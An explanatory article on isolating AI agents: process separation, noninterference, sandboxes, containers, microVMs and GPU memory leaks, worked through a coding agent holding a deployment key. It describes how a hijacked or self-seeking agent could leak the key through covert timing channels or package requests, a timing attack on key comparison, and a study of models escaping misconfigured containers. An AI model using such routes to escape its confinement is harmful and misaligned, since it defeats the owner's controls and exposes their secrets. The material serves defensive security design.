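# Process isolation and memory separation for AI agents, and how side channels leak through them

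## What isolation promises for an AI agent, and what counts as a leak

In computer security, isolation means arranging programs so that one can read, change or influence another only through deliberately opened channels. The usual unit is the process, a running program to which the operating system gives its own memory and permissions. Stronger forms put each program in its own virtual machine or on its own computer. Developers now apply these techniques to AI agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them call tools, run code and keep memory. An agent often runs unreviewed programs on its owner's data after reading text that strangers wrote.

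Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, argue that many failures that researchers name separately (injected instructions, misused tools, poisoned memory) come from a loss of separation between parts of the system. They see designers converging on splitting the agent's "brain" from its "hands" as a remedy, and enforcing the split through the system's structure instead of the prompt.

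### The parts of an agent

An agent has a model server, which runs the language model and returns text, and a controlling program, which decides what to send to the server and what to do with the reply. The agent also has tools (such as web search and a mail client), a code runner that executes generated programs, a memory store that persists after the conversation ends, and credentials for other services.

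*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's parts work together. When a message or scheduled trigger arrives, the controlling program fetches the session history and any relevant memories, combines them with the tool descriptions and the request, and sends everything to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches its step limit.

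The model never touches a file itself. Every effect passes through the controlling program, so that program is the natural place for a check. Pirch and colleagues compare it to a kernel, the privileged core of an operating system, and the model to an untrusted user who can only make requests of it. The four agents they tested fell short of this comparison. All of them mixed trusted and untrusted text in one model context and checked file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. An attacker who subverts the input handling therefore already has the same privileges as the code that checks file access. They tested open, extensible assistants in the style of OpenClaw, which run in an environment the user controls, and left out coding agents, reasoning that these run under tighter control.

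The running example is a coding agent that works on a customer's source files. To release the finished software, it needs a deployment service that accepts requests only from a holder of a 256-bit secret key. Its code runner is on a rented cloud machine, and the same physical machine hosts a co-tenant, meaning another customer's workload.

The key is only 256 bits, so a channel too slow to steal 100 megabytes of source files can still be fast enough to steal the key. At one bit per second, leaking the key would take a little over four minutes, while leaking the files would take about 25 years.

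### Who must be kept from what

An agent may simply make a mistake, such as misreading a request and deleting the wrong directory, or printing the key into a log that the whole team can read. Isolation then has to keep the agent's commands away from files and privileges that the job does not require. Nobody is deliberately trying to get data out, so ordinary permission checks help a lot and subtle leaks hardly matter.

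In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where the agent will read it, such as in a software library's documentation, and the model follows it as if the customer had written it. This in effect gives the attacker the agent's permissions. Keeping the files and the key from the attacker requires controlling every route from the agent's code to the outside. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach) for agent code on Linux. The sandbox has to block transfers to hosts that an attacker controls, but it can't block all network access because agents legitimately need model services, package registries and documentation servers.

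An agent might also seek access that it was not given, even if its input contains no hostile text. Filtering the input does not prevent this. The key must now be kept from the model itself and all the code it writes, and the model must have no way to alter the controls that confine it. It may not need an outside accomplice, because if it obtains the key, it can use the deployment service directly.

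If a co-tenant is hostile, the agent is the victim and may be working correctly. The co-tenant must not learn the key or what the files contain. It has no permissions on the customer's account to abuse, but it shares the processor and memory with the agent, and perhaps the model server. An attacker can also combine the threats by hijacking the agent and renting the neighbouring virtual machine to pick up signals from it.

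### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem of keeping an untrusted program from leaking data is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data. Even if the system prevents all unauthorized access, the service can still do its job badly or pass the data to its owner. The customer would have the wrong output as evidence of the first failure, but would generally not notice the second. The confinement problem is to constrain an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak the data, even if the constraint stops the program from working.

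Lampson listed several ways a service can leak data to its owner. It can store the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file, send a message, or encode a few bits in the bill for its work. A subtler method requires only permission to read. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. If the service may read a file that its owner may write, it can open the file to signal a one and close it to signal a zero. The owner learns the bit by trying to open the file for writing, which fails if the service has it open. With three such files, one for the data and two to mark "sent" and "received", the service can transmit a stream of bits using only operations it is allowed to perform.

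His last example uses no files. The service sends a message by varying how much it computes and reads from disk, and another program receives it by observing the machine's changing speed. This channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but a suitable code gets the message through reliably as long as the service has any effect on the machine's speed.

He sorted the routes into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Later writers call storage channels covert too. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would be enough, but he thought it impractical. A weaker rule lets the program call others if they are trusted or also confined. For the remaining channels, the caller must specify in advance what the program may send through them, and the system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing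 the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. Where this slows the system too much, one can instead limit the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it carries data reliably.

The coding agent fits these rules badly. It cannot work without calling the model server, so the customer must trust that server or confine it too. Lampson also required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next, but an agent's memory store exists to keep information between calls.

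In his 1975 reply, Steven Lipner concluded that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably, according to lecture notes from Purdue University. Removing timing channels would require each program to see a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. Lipner doubted that this was possible when users also have a sense of time from outside the system, as an agent with network access does because it can get the time from a remote server.

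### Rushby's separation kernel

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes a design in which every component sits in its own locked box, with a few visible wires between the boxes. The physical separation provides most of the security, so only the components that guard a wire need close examination. A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on one processor. Its only job is to give each component the specified wires and an environment that is indistinguishable, to that component, from a private machine. The guarding components control what may pass along a wire, and the kernel has no policy on it.

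His example was a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A "red" side handles readable text and a "black" side faces the network. Message bodies pass from red to black through an encryption unit, but the network has to read the headers, so these travel on a second wire that bypasses the encryption. The red software is too large to verify, so a small "censor" on the bypass checks that whatever passes looks like a legitimate header. This reduces the amount of data that can be smuggled out to an acceptable level, but not to zero. In the coding agent, a proxy between the code runner and the package registry serves as the censor.

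A working kernel of this type, the Secure User Environment, ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and occupied about 5,000 words of memory. The designers kept it small by giving each component a fixed partition of memory and banning direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without going through the protection hardware.

To verify such a kernel, Rushby defined a function for each component that extracts, from the state of the real machine, the private machine that the component appears to have. For two components, red and black, these functions are RED and BLACK. If an operation on red's behalf takes the real machine from state X to state Y, then BLACK(X) must equal BLACK(Y), and the result for red must be exactly what its private machine would have produced. Further conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. None of them, as he states them informally, concerns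 how long a component waits for its turn. In the Secure User Environment, a component kept the processor until it yielded, so another component with a clock could have detected a long turn.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied the definition that most later work on the subject starts from. They describe a system as a machine with states. Users issue commands, each command may change the state, and an output function gives what each user sees in each state. Let w be any sequence of commands by any users. Write view(v, w) for what user v sees after w, and purge(G, w) for the same sequence with every command by the members of a group G struck out. Then G does not interfere with a second group H if, for every w and every v in H,

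view(v, w) = view(v, purge(G, w)).

The equation means that removing everything G did leaves H's observations unchanged. If it holds with the coding agent in G and the co-tenant in H, nothing the co-tenant sees can depend on whether the agent used the key, or on whether it ran at all.

Whether a system passes the test depends on what "sees" includes. Suppose a loop run by the co-tenant takes 12 milliseconds while the agent works and 10 when the agent is idle. The system fails if the output function includes clock readings, but passes if it includes only files and screens. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function holds all the information the system gives its users, and they set aside whatever users learn by other means. Purdue University's lecture notes on the definition, *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, add that including covert channels among the observations makes them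 no easier to stop.

The notes also explain why no monitor can enforce noninterference by watching an agent. Noninterference compares what happens under different inputs, but a monitor observes only one run. An agent can therefore leak information even if every action in its log looks proper.

Taken literally, the definition is also too strict for most useful systems. The coding agent, for example, has to affect the deployment service. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, addresses the same problem in the encryption device. Red must influence black, since all the data comes from red, but only through the encryption unit or the bypass. The solution, which Rushby credits to Haigh and Young, is to delete only those red actions that are not followed by an action of a permitted intermediary. Rushby also reports that his earlier proof method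 for such systems, which removed the permitted wires and showed that the remaining parts were isolated, was subtly flawed. His method for proving complete separation needed only minor corrections.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) extends noninterference to agents with a small programming language and a machine-checked proof that every agent written in it has the property. As with any such theorem, the guarantee covers only the observations included in the formal model.

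### Why access control does not secure it

Access control is a set of rules about which program may read or write which object. Purdue University compares defining security by such rules to defining secure encryption by naming one algorithm, because each definition describes a mechanism but not what it should achieve.

Rushby proved that the mechanism enforces the policy if two conditions and three assumptions hold. First, if one party can write an object that another can read, the policy must permit a flow from the first to the second. Second, if the policy permits a flow, the receiver must be able to read everything the sender can. The assumptions are that what a program gets back from an action depends only on objects it may read, that any new value it writes depends only on those objects, and that it changes nothing it lacks permission to change.

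Lampson's file trick violates the first assumption. Whether a file opens depends on a lock, which is state that the access rules never listed as an object. Processors contain a lot of such state. A processor cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and programs often share one. How long a read takes depends on what the cache holds, and therefore on what the other programs have been doing. This timing varies even when the page tables, the hardware's record of which memory each program can address, are correct. Once elapsed time counts as part of what a program observes, permission rules over files and memory no longer guarantee noninterference.

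### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is an unintended effect, such as timing, from which an observer learns a secret without the victim's cooperation. For example, if the deployment service compares a submitted key with the real one byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch, a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker can try all 256 values for that byte, keep the one that takes longest to fail, and move on to the next byte. For a 32-byte key, this takes at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses, not counting the repetitions needed to average out noise, compared with 2²⁵⁶ possible keys for blind guessing.

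A covert channel is an unintended means of communication between a sender and a receiver who cooperate. Suppose the hijacked agent has read the key but has no network route to the attacker. It can compute hard for one second to send a one and idle for a second to send a zero, while the attacker's program, running on the same processor, reads the bits by timing its own work. A shared processor can serve as a side channel or a covert channel. The receiver's task is easier in a covert channel because the sender can choose a strong signal and repeat it, but the attacker must already control code inside the isolated environment.

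### How isolation fails

The rule may be right but its enforcement flawed, so that a bug in the controlling program, the kernel or the virtual machine software lets the agent's code past it. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw in the roughly six months after its release in November 2025, 5 of them critical and 41 of high severity. Such a flaw can expose the customer's files and the key at once, and the developer fixes it with a patch.

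The agent can also misuse a service it is allowed to use. If the coding agent is allowed to contact a package registry, it can upload the source files as a package or spell out the key in the names of packages it requests. The sandbox has worked as configured, so there is nothing to patch. The defender has to narrow the service or inspect what goes through it, as Rushby's censor did.

Lastly, information can leak through shared resources without any bug or misused permission. The paper *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes the typical covert channel as a side effect of trusted software working properly. Removing such a channel requires either ending the sharing or accepting some loss of speed to hide its effects.

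One might expect the first two kinds of failure to cause most of the damage, because an attacker with an open network route has little reason to measure cache timings. The vulnerability count is weak evidence for this. It comes from a class of agents more exposed than coding agents, and it includes only flaws that people have found, whereas a leak, as Lampson observed, usually leaves no sign that it happened. The right priority also depends on where the agent runs. *Sandlock* excludes kernel vulnerabilities and side channels from its threat model, which is reasonable for a sandbox on a developer's own workstation. On the rented machine in the example, the same exclusion would leave the threat from the co-tenant unaddressed.

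## How processes and address spaces keep memory apart

Operating systems usually keep programs on one machine out of each other's data by giving each process its own address space, the set of memory addresses it can refer to. If the coding agent's deployment key is in one process and its generated code runs in another, no address the generated code can use refers to the key. The processor enforces this on every memory access, using tables the kernel maintains.

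### One memory read, step by step

A program uses virtual addresses, which have a meaning only within its own process. Before the processor can fetch anything, a component called the memory management unit (MMU) has to translate the virtual address into a physical one, which identifies a location in the memory chips. The kernel divides memory into pages, usually of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), and keeps a page table for each process. The table records which physical page, or frame, lies behind each virtual page. The Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* describes the machinery, and a read works like this:

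1. The MMU splits the virtual address into a page number and an offset within the page. The offset takes 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096.
2. It looks for the page number in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent translations.
3. If the translation is missing there, the MMU searches the page table in memory. The table is a tree, so the kernel can leave out whole branches for unused ranges of addresses.
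4. The MMU checks the page's permissions, which state whether the process may read, write or execute it.
5. If the permissions allow the read, the processor fetches the data. If they don't, or if no translation exists, the MMU triggers a page fault, which pauses the program and starts a routine in the kernel.

Linux defines five levels for the tree. On Intel processors since the Ice Lake generation, virtual addresses can have 57 bits, according to lecture slides by Kim (2026). Nine bits select an entry at each of the five levels, and the remaining 12 are the offset.

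Most page faults are harmless. The kernel often waits to assign a frame until a program first uses the page, and it moves rarely used pages to disk when memory runs short. In both cases, the kernel handles the fault by filling in the missing page table entry, and the program continues. If the process isn't allowed to access the address, Linux sends it a segmentation fault signal, which usually terminates the process.

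Suppose the code runner and the process holding the key both read virtual address 0x00403A10. Each hexadecimal digit represents four bits, so the last three digits are the 12-bit offset and the rest is the page number.

| | Code runner | Key-holding process |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual address | 0x00403A10 | 0x00403A10 |
| Page number | 0x00403 | 0x00403 |
| Offset | 0xA10 | 0xA10 |
| Frame listed in its page table | 0x1F2B7 | 0x08C44 |
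| Physical address | 0x1F2B7A10 | 0x08C44A10 |

The code runner cannot reach the key through any virtual address, because its page table has no entry for frame 0x08C44. When the kernel switches between the two processes, it loads the location of the new process's page table into a processor register, and the same virtual address then maps to a different physical frame.

### Kernel mode, system calls and devices

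This works only if a program cannot edit its own page table, so processors have at least two modes. In user mode, where ordinary programs run, the processor blocks instructions that would change the page-table register or control a device. The page tables are in memory that programs in this mode cannot access. These restrictions do not apply in kernel mode.

A program that needs a file or a network connection makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The processor switches to kernel mode and jumps to an entry point the kernel set in advance, so the program cannot choose where kernel code starts running. The kernel checks the request, carries it out if the process has the necessary rights, and returns to user mode.

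Cooperating processes set up inter-process communication through the kernel. With a pipe or a socket, the kernel copies each message from the sender to the receiver. With shared memory, the kernel maps the same physical frame in both page tables, which is faster but lets the sender change a message after the receiver has checked it. Copying is safer when one side is untrusted. The kernel can also let one process read another's memory for debugging, and many systems allow this between processes under the same user account. Two such processes may therefore be much less separate than their page tables alone would make them.

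The processor's MMU does not check direct memory access by devices such as network cards and graphics processors, so the designers of Rushby's example kernel banned such access. Current machines usually have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates the addresses that devices use. The kernel fills in the IOMMU's tables, and a device can reach only the frames listed there.

Mondoo's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-58409* describes a flaw that let an unprivileged program use improper system calls to make a graphics processor write to arbitrary physical pages, including pages in use by the kernel. The program's page table doesn't prevent this because the device does the writing. An IOMMU limits the damage only if the kernel has given the device a table that maps few pages.

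### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Page tables keep processes apart, but a developer has to decide what goes into each process. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, is the standard example. Its server has to interpret data from strangers before they log in. It also needs the host key, which proves the server's identity, and superuser rights, which let it act as any user. When one process handled all of this, a single bug in the code that reads network packets could give a stranger control of the machine.

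In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the server into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged child. The child handles all network traffic. Before login, it runs under an otherwise unused user account, with an empty directory as its entire file system. When it needs something that requires privileges, it sends the monitor a request over a socket.

The design of those requests matters as much as the split. To prove the server's identity, the child sends the monitor a hash of the values exchanged with the client, and the monitor returns a signature. No request returns the key. The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed and accepts only the requests allowed at that stage, some of them only once. If the child makes any other request, the monitor shuts down. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new child with only the user's rights.

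Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000 new ones. Counting libraries, 68% of the code then ran without privileges, and the monitor itself had only 900 lines. They estimated that two thirds of future bugs would no longer give an attacker extra privileges, although this assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. Their review of five real flaws, some of them unknown when they wrote the monitor, is better evidence. It shows that the split would have stopped attackers from gaining superuser rights through any of the five. Performance barely changed, with an uncompressed login taking 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767.

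An attacker who takes over the child can still open network connections from inside the machine, collect information such as the list of running processes, and use up memory or processor time. The attacker can also send the monitor malformed requests to look for bugs in it. The analysis assumes that the kernel's system calls are secure.

OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory, and its developers are still tightening it after more than twenty years. In release 10.0, OpenSSH (2025) moved the login code into a separate program so that it has an "entirely disjoint address space" from the code for the rest of the connection. Heise's *OpenSSH 10 relies on standards for quantum-safe key exchange* connects this change to a history of serious flaws in the login stage, such as regreSSHion in 2024. In release 10.4, OpenSSH (2026) added stricter checks on the data that the separated processes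 pass to each other. On Linux, the server now also stops if it cannot switch on its system-call sandbox, where previously it logged the error and continued. Release 10.5 lets each host key sign at most once when a client asks the server to prove that it owns its keys.

### Splitting the coding agent

The same method suggests a division of the coding agent into five processes, each under its own user account.

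| Process | What it holds | What it may send |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling program | The conversation and tool descriptions | Prompts to the model server, commands to the code runner, notes to the memory store, release requests to the key holder |
| Code runner | A working copy of the source files | Results to the controlling program, package requests to the proxy |
| Proxy | A list of permitted package registries | Checked requests to those registries, packages to the code runner |
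| Memory store | Notes from earlier sessions | Notes that the controlling program asks for |
| Key holder | The deployment key | Releases to the deployment service, "done" or "refused" to the controlling program |

A release request should have a fixed format, such as a project name and the hash of a finished build. The key holder then never has to interpret free text, so it can be a small program with little for an attacker to exploit. It can also apply rules that depend on the stage of the work, as OpenSSH's monitor does, and accept only one release per human approval. Pirch and colleagues found that the agents they tested lacked this separation.

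Isolation also depends on how the developer starts these processes. On Unix-like systems, a process can create a child by copying itself, so the child starts with the parent's memory contents. If the controlling program loads the key first and then creates the code runner this way, the generated code may find the key in its own address space. The developer can avoid this by starting the key holder as a separate program that reads the key itself.

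With this arrangement, a prompt injection that takes over the code runner or the controlling program cannot read the key, but it can still misuse the permitted messages. A hijacked controlling program can send a correctly formatted request, with a valid hash, to release a build that contains a back door. A hijacked code runner can put pieces of the source files into package requests. Separate address spaces don't prevent this misuse, so the rules in the key holder and the proxy have to.

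### Isolation inside one process

Switching between processes takes time because the kernel has to save one program's state and load another's page table. Several techniques avoid this delay by separating parts of a program within one address space.

Memory protection keys are a hardware feature of recent Intel and AMD processors, among others. Each page-table entry has a four-bit label, which allows 16 groups of pages. A 32-bit register called PKRU holds two bits for each group, one to forbid all data access and one to forbid writing, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Protection Keys* explains. A program can keep a secret in one group and open that group only while trusted code runs. The program changes the register with an ordinary user-mode instruction, without a system call, in about 11 to 260 processor cycles on Intel machines. At 260 cycles each, 100,000 switches per second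 take 1% of a 2.6 GHz processor's time.

This hardware is fast because it leaves out the kernel, but that also lets any code in the process run the instruction that opens every group. *The Endokernel* (2021) therefore calls it "fast but insecure isolation". Developers have to add protection in software. According to *Unlimited Lives* (2022), the program must never have memory that is both writable and executable, since an attacker could write the instruction there. It also needs control-flow integrity, which restricts the program to jumps its developer intended, so an attacker cannot jump to an existing copy of the instruction.

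WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, relies on the compiler to keep memory separate. A module refers to its memory by offsets from the start of a block, and the compiler adds a check that each access stays inside the block. The runtime, the program that loads and runs the module, can often make this check take almost no time. Because a 32-bit offset can reach at most 4 GiB, the runtime reserves that much address space for the module and assigns no physical memory to the unused part, so a stray access causes a page fault. The module can call outside functions only if the runtime has supplied them.

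What distinguishes these methods is largely their trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold.

| | Separate processes | Memory protection keys | WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a switch | Usually thousands of cycles | About 11 to 260 cycles on Intel | Close to an ordinary function call |
| Trusted computing base | Processor and kernel | Processor, kernel, and the code that guards the register | Processor, kernel, compiler and runtime |
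| A bug in the isolated part exposes | Memory of that process | Its own group of pages, if the guards hold | The module's own memory |
| A bug in the added guards or compiler exposes | Not applicable | The whole process | The whole process |

A kernel bug can expose everything in all three cases. The in-process methods also depend on other software working correctly, and they leave the secret in an address space where a faulty check is enough to expose it.

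Newer designs are meant to support more compartments while keeping switches fast. *NanoZone* (2025), a system for Arm processors, switches between zones of one program's memory in 74 cycles in the fast case, but switches that need privileged software take over 6,100. With 28 zones, 98% of switches were fast and the average was 256 cycles. The full set of protections slowed the tested programs by 7% on average.

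Whether the speed is worth the larger trusted computing base depends on how often the program switches. *ERIM* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues, 2018) considers page-table isolation acceptable for a library of secrets that a program calls infrequently. An agent's key holder fits that description, since the agent may use it a few times a day. A process switch also takes only a few microseconds, typically far less than a model's reply, so the key belongs in a separate process. In-process isolation makes more sense for small tools that the controlling program calls thousands of times per second, provided the process holds no valuable secret.

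### What separate address spaces leave shared

A page table controls which memory a process can name. Two processes on the same computer normally still share the following:

- The kernel. Every process makes system calls to the same kernel, which can reach all memory, so one exploitable bug can undo every separation described so far. Linux also used to list the kernel's memory in each process's page table, with only a permission bit to protect it. Since version 4.15 it can give the kernel a separate table and leave only a small part in the process's own, as Kim describes. The change was a response to Meltdown, an attack that used speculative execution (running instructions before the processor knows whether they are needed) to get past the permission bit.
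- Files. Their sizes and timestamps can carry a signal, as the locks did in Lampson's example. The kernel also keeps recently used file contents in memory, and two programs that use the same library usually share one physical copy of it.
- Processor caches and TLBs. These have limited room, so one process's data pushes out another's, and the next read takes longer.
- Branch predictors. The processor records which way a program's past decisions went in order to guess the next ones, and programs that run on the same core may use the same records.
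- The memory bus. Heavy traffic from one process slows memory access for the others.
- The graphics processor. It has its own memory and caches, and its own software decides whose work runs when.

Sandboxes and virtual machines reduce how much of the kernel an agent's code can reach, but the code still shares hardware with other programs. Caches, predictors and the bus normally reveal another program's data only indirectly, through timing, but on several graphics processors a program could read that data directly.

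### LeftoverLocals

A graphics processor (GPU) performs many simple calculations in parallel, and most language models run on GPUs. A GPU consists of compute units, each with a small, fast store called local memory, typically 16 to 64 KB. Programs copy values they will use repeatedly into local memory.

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that some GPUs did not clear local memory between one GPU program and the next. The second program could read whatever the first left behind, even if the first belonged to another user or ran in another container. To test this, the researchers ran one program that filled local memory with a known value and a second that looked for that value. They tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on models from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD.

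Larger GPUs leaked more. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 MB each time a GPU program ran, or 181 MB over one query to a model with seven billion parameters. This was enough to reconstruct another user's chat responses with only occasional wrong or missing words. The input to the model's last layer is 4 KB, which fits in local memory, and the researchers could download the rest of what they needed because the model was public.

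The attack works only if the attacker's program runs on the same GPU while the victim is using it. The demonstration relied on a public model, and Sorensen and Khlaaf simplified the attack by replacing one of the model software's calculation routines with a more conventional version. They thought large cloud providers were unlikely to be vulnerable, since these rarely share a GPU between customers without partitioning it, but they had no conclusive evidence. The leak did occur on ordinary Linux servers with several users. If the coding agent's model runs on such a server, any source code or key that the model repeats in its reply could leak.

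CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure of LeftoverLocals, describes it as a failure to isolate process memory. The attacker reads the data directly, without timing or inference, so it is not a side channel in that sense. The CPU's page tables worked correctly throughout, but they do not control access to a GPU's local memory.

The fix is to clear local memory before another program can start. AMD's open-source driver already ran a clearing program after each job, but the GPU could run an attacker's program between the two, so the clearing has to be part of the same uninterrupted step as the job.

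By February 2024, Apple had confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked when the researchers retested it that January. Qualcomm had issued a firmware patch for some devices. Imagination, whose GPUs had leaked in Google's tests, had released a fix in December 2023. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected.

AMD took longer, and began releasing driver updates in May 2024. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the updates add a mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears the GPU's registers between them. An administrator has to enable the mode, which is off by default because it can slow down a GPU that several processes share. When AMD last revised its list, in July 2025, fixes for some older consumer cards were still due that October.

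A similar flaw has appeared in another part of the GPU. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36353* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes insufficient clearing of global memory, the large main store that all compute units share. Anyone who runs models for several users on one GPU therefore has to check how the driver clears each kind of memory and, on AMD hardware, whether the protective mode is on.

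## Sandboxes and virtual machines for the code an agent runs

Separate address spaces keep the deployment key out of the code runner's memory, but they don't stop generated code from opening files or network connections. A process normally has all the rights of the user who started it. On a developer's laptop, a generated script could therefore read the developer's login keys and send them anywhere. A sandbox removes most of these rights.

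Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the code inside them shares with the host (the machine they run on). Code in a process sandbox uses the host's kernel and files. A container has its own files but uses the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. A microVM gives the code its own complete kernel on virtual hardware.

### Process sandboxes

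A process sandbox runs the code as an ordinary process and has the host's kernel refuse some of its requests. On Linux, developers build such sandboxes from these kernel features:

- Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system, such as the file tree, the list of running processes or the network. A process in an empty network namespace has no network card to send anything through.
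- Seccomp filters system calls. Before the kernel carries out a call, it runs a small filter program that can allow the call, refuse it or refer it to another process.
- Landlock restricts files and network ports. A process without administrator rights can use it to give up access to everything except the directories and ports on a list, and it can't get that access back.

Suppose generated code tries to read a file in the developer's home directory. It makes a system call that points to the file's name. The seccomp filter can identify the call but not the file, because it can't read the name from the process's memory. The kernel then looks up the file, finds that the Landlock rules don't cover its directory, and returns an error. If the file is in the project directory, the kernel reads it from the host's disk as it would for any program. Landlock checks a file when a process opens it, so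 files that were already open stay readable.

A network request fails if the process's namespace has no network, if the seccomp filter blocks the system call, or if the port isn't on Landlock's list of allowed ports. The host's kernel makes all of these checks, so the user still has to trust it. But the seccomp filter limits the system calls the code can use to exploit a kernel bug.

### How Sandlock combines them

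*Sandlock* describes a tool that combines two Linux kernel features, Landlock and seccomp, and runs without administrator rights. The kernel features enforce every rule that can be fixed in advance, such as which directories the code may write to. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the program does while it runs. If neither can enforce a rule reliably, the tool refuses the operation.

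Landlock can restrict connections by port but not by host, so a rule such as "only the package registry" needs the supervisor. It works as follows:

1. When the sandbox starts, it looks up the address of each permitted host once and keeps the result.
2. When the code tries to connect somewhere, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the destination address out of the process's memory and checks the copy against the list.
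4. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection on the process's behalf, using its own copy.

The last step is needed because, if the kernel resumed the original call, it would read the address from the process's memory again, and another thread could have changed the address after the check.

The supervisor can also send the confined program's web requests through a local proxy that checks the method, host and path. This works for encrypted traffic only if the program trusts the sandbox's certificate. File changes can go into a separate layer, which the user keeps or discards when the program ends, but network requests can't be undone.

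On one six-core workstation, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in the sandbox, 5 more than without it. The container software Docker took 44 times as long. The database server Redis handled 75,200 writes per second in the sandbox and 75,500 outside it, but in Docker it reached only about 76% of the unconfined speed. The supervisor slows small network messages, raising the round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. Since a call to a language model takes at least 100 milliseconds, an agent's user wouldn't notice the delays the sandbox adds.

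There is much less evidence that the sandbox is secure than that it is fast. Its developers ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file or contacting a host that wasn't on the list, and the sandbox behaved as intended in all ten. This shows that the rules work in ordinary use, but nobody in the evaluation tried to bypass them. The limits on memory and processes also depend on the supervisor intercepting the right calls, and the developers consider the kernel's own limits stronger against a hostile program. They recommend a microVM when hostile customers share a machine.

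Many agent developers use a simpler control, a list of forbidden commands. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviews 39 papers, including a test of 1,709 such lists from public repositories. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A program with a different name can have the same effect as a forbidden command, so *Sandlock* uses command names as a signal for monitoring and relies on file and network rules for containment.

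### Containers

A container packages a program with the files it needs and uses namespaces so that the program appears to have a machine to itself. Control groups, another kernel feature, limit the program's processor time and memory, and a default seccomp filter blocks some system calls.

When code in a container reads a file, the host's kernel looks up the name in the container's own file tree. The kernel assembles this tree from read-only layers, which several containers can share, and a writable layer on top. The tree doesn't include the developer's home directory unless someone mounts it. Network requests go through a virtual network card to the host, where firewall rules or a proxy can stop them. Docker forwards this traffic by default, so a container doesn't prevent uploads unless someone adds these controls.

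With a container, the user has to trust the host's kernel, as with a process sandbox, and also the setup software, which often has administrator rights. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and many other tools. The flaw exposed the host's files to a malicious container, and runc's developers have since patched it.

Configuration is a more common problem. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 18 tasks, giving them a shell in containers with known weaknesses, each inside a protective virtual machine. Leading models reliably escaped through common misconfigurations but solved none of the hardest tasks. Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview saturated the set. The researchers had planted the weaknesses and told the models to escape, so the results don't measure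 how often a patched and correctly configured container fails, but they do mean that a developer can't count on an agent overlooking a known mistake.

### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, reduces the code's direct contact with the host's kernel. It intercepts the code's system calls and does most of a kernel's work itself, as an ordinary program without kernel privileges.

When the code reads a file, gVisor interprets the request, checks permissions and fetches the contents from the host using a much smaller set of system calls. It also implements the internet protocols itself, so for a network request it builds the packets and passes them to the host, which applies the same firewall rules as it does for a container.

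gVisor sits between the agent's code and the host's kernel, so a bug in that kernel is harder to reach. In a July 2026 talk reported by the technology news site The Stack, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj explained that an attacker might first have to compromise gVisor and then use a second flaw to get into the host. The user trusts gVisor to keep the code away from the kernel, and trusts the kernel to withstand whatever gets through.

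The interception slows down programs that make many system calls. Some programs also depend on details of Linux that gVisor doesn't reproduce exactly. *Sandlock* cites build tools as an example where both problems matter, and coding agents run build tools often.

### MicroVMs

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, on what appears to be a complete computer. The guest kernel fills in page tables as usual, but the processor translates the "physical" addresses in them into real physical addresses, using a second set of tables that only the hypervisor can change. Even an attacker who controls the guest kernel therefore has no address for the host's memory.

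A microVM keeps the virtual computer simple, with few devices beyond a disk and a network card. In Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, the guest kernel handles a file read by looking up the file on its virtual disk. If the contents are already in the guest's memory, the host isn't involved. Otherwise, the guest kernel requests a numbered block from the virtual disk, and a host process called the virtual machine monitor, which imitates the disk, reads that block from a file on the host. The host never interprets a file name from the guest. For a network request, the guest kernel builds a packet and gives it to the virtual network card. The monitor then passes the packet to the host's network, where it is handled according to firewall rules.

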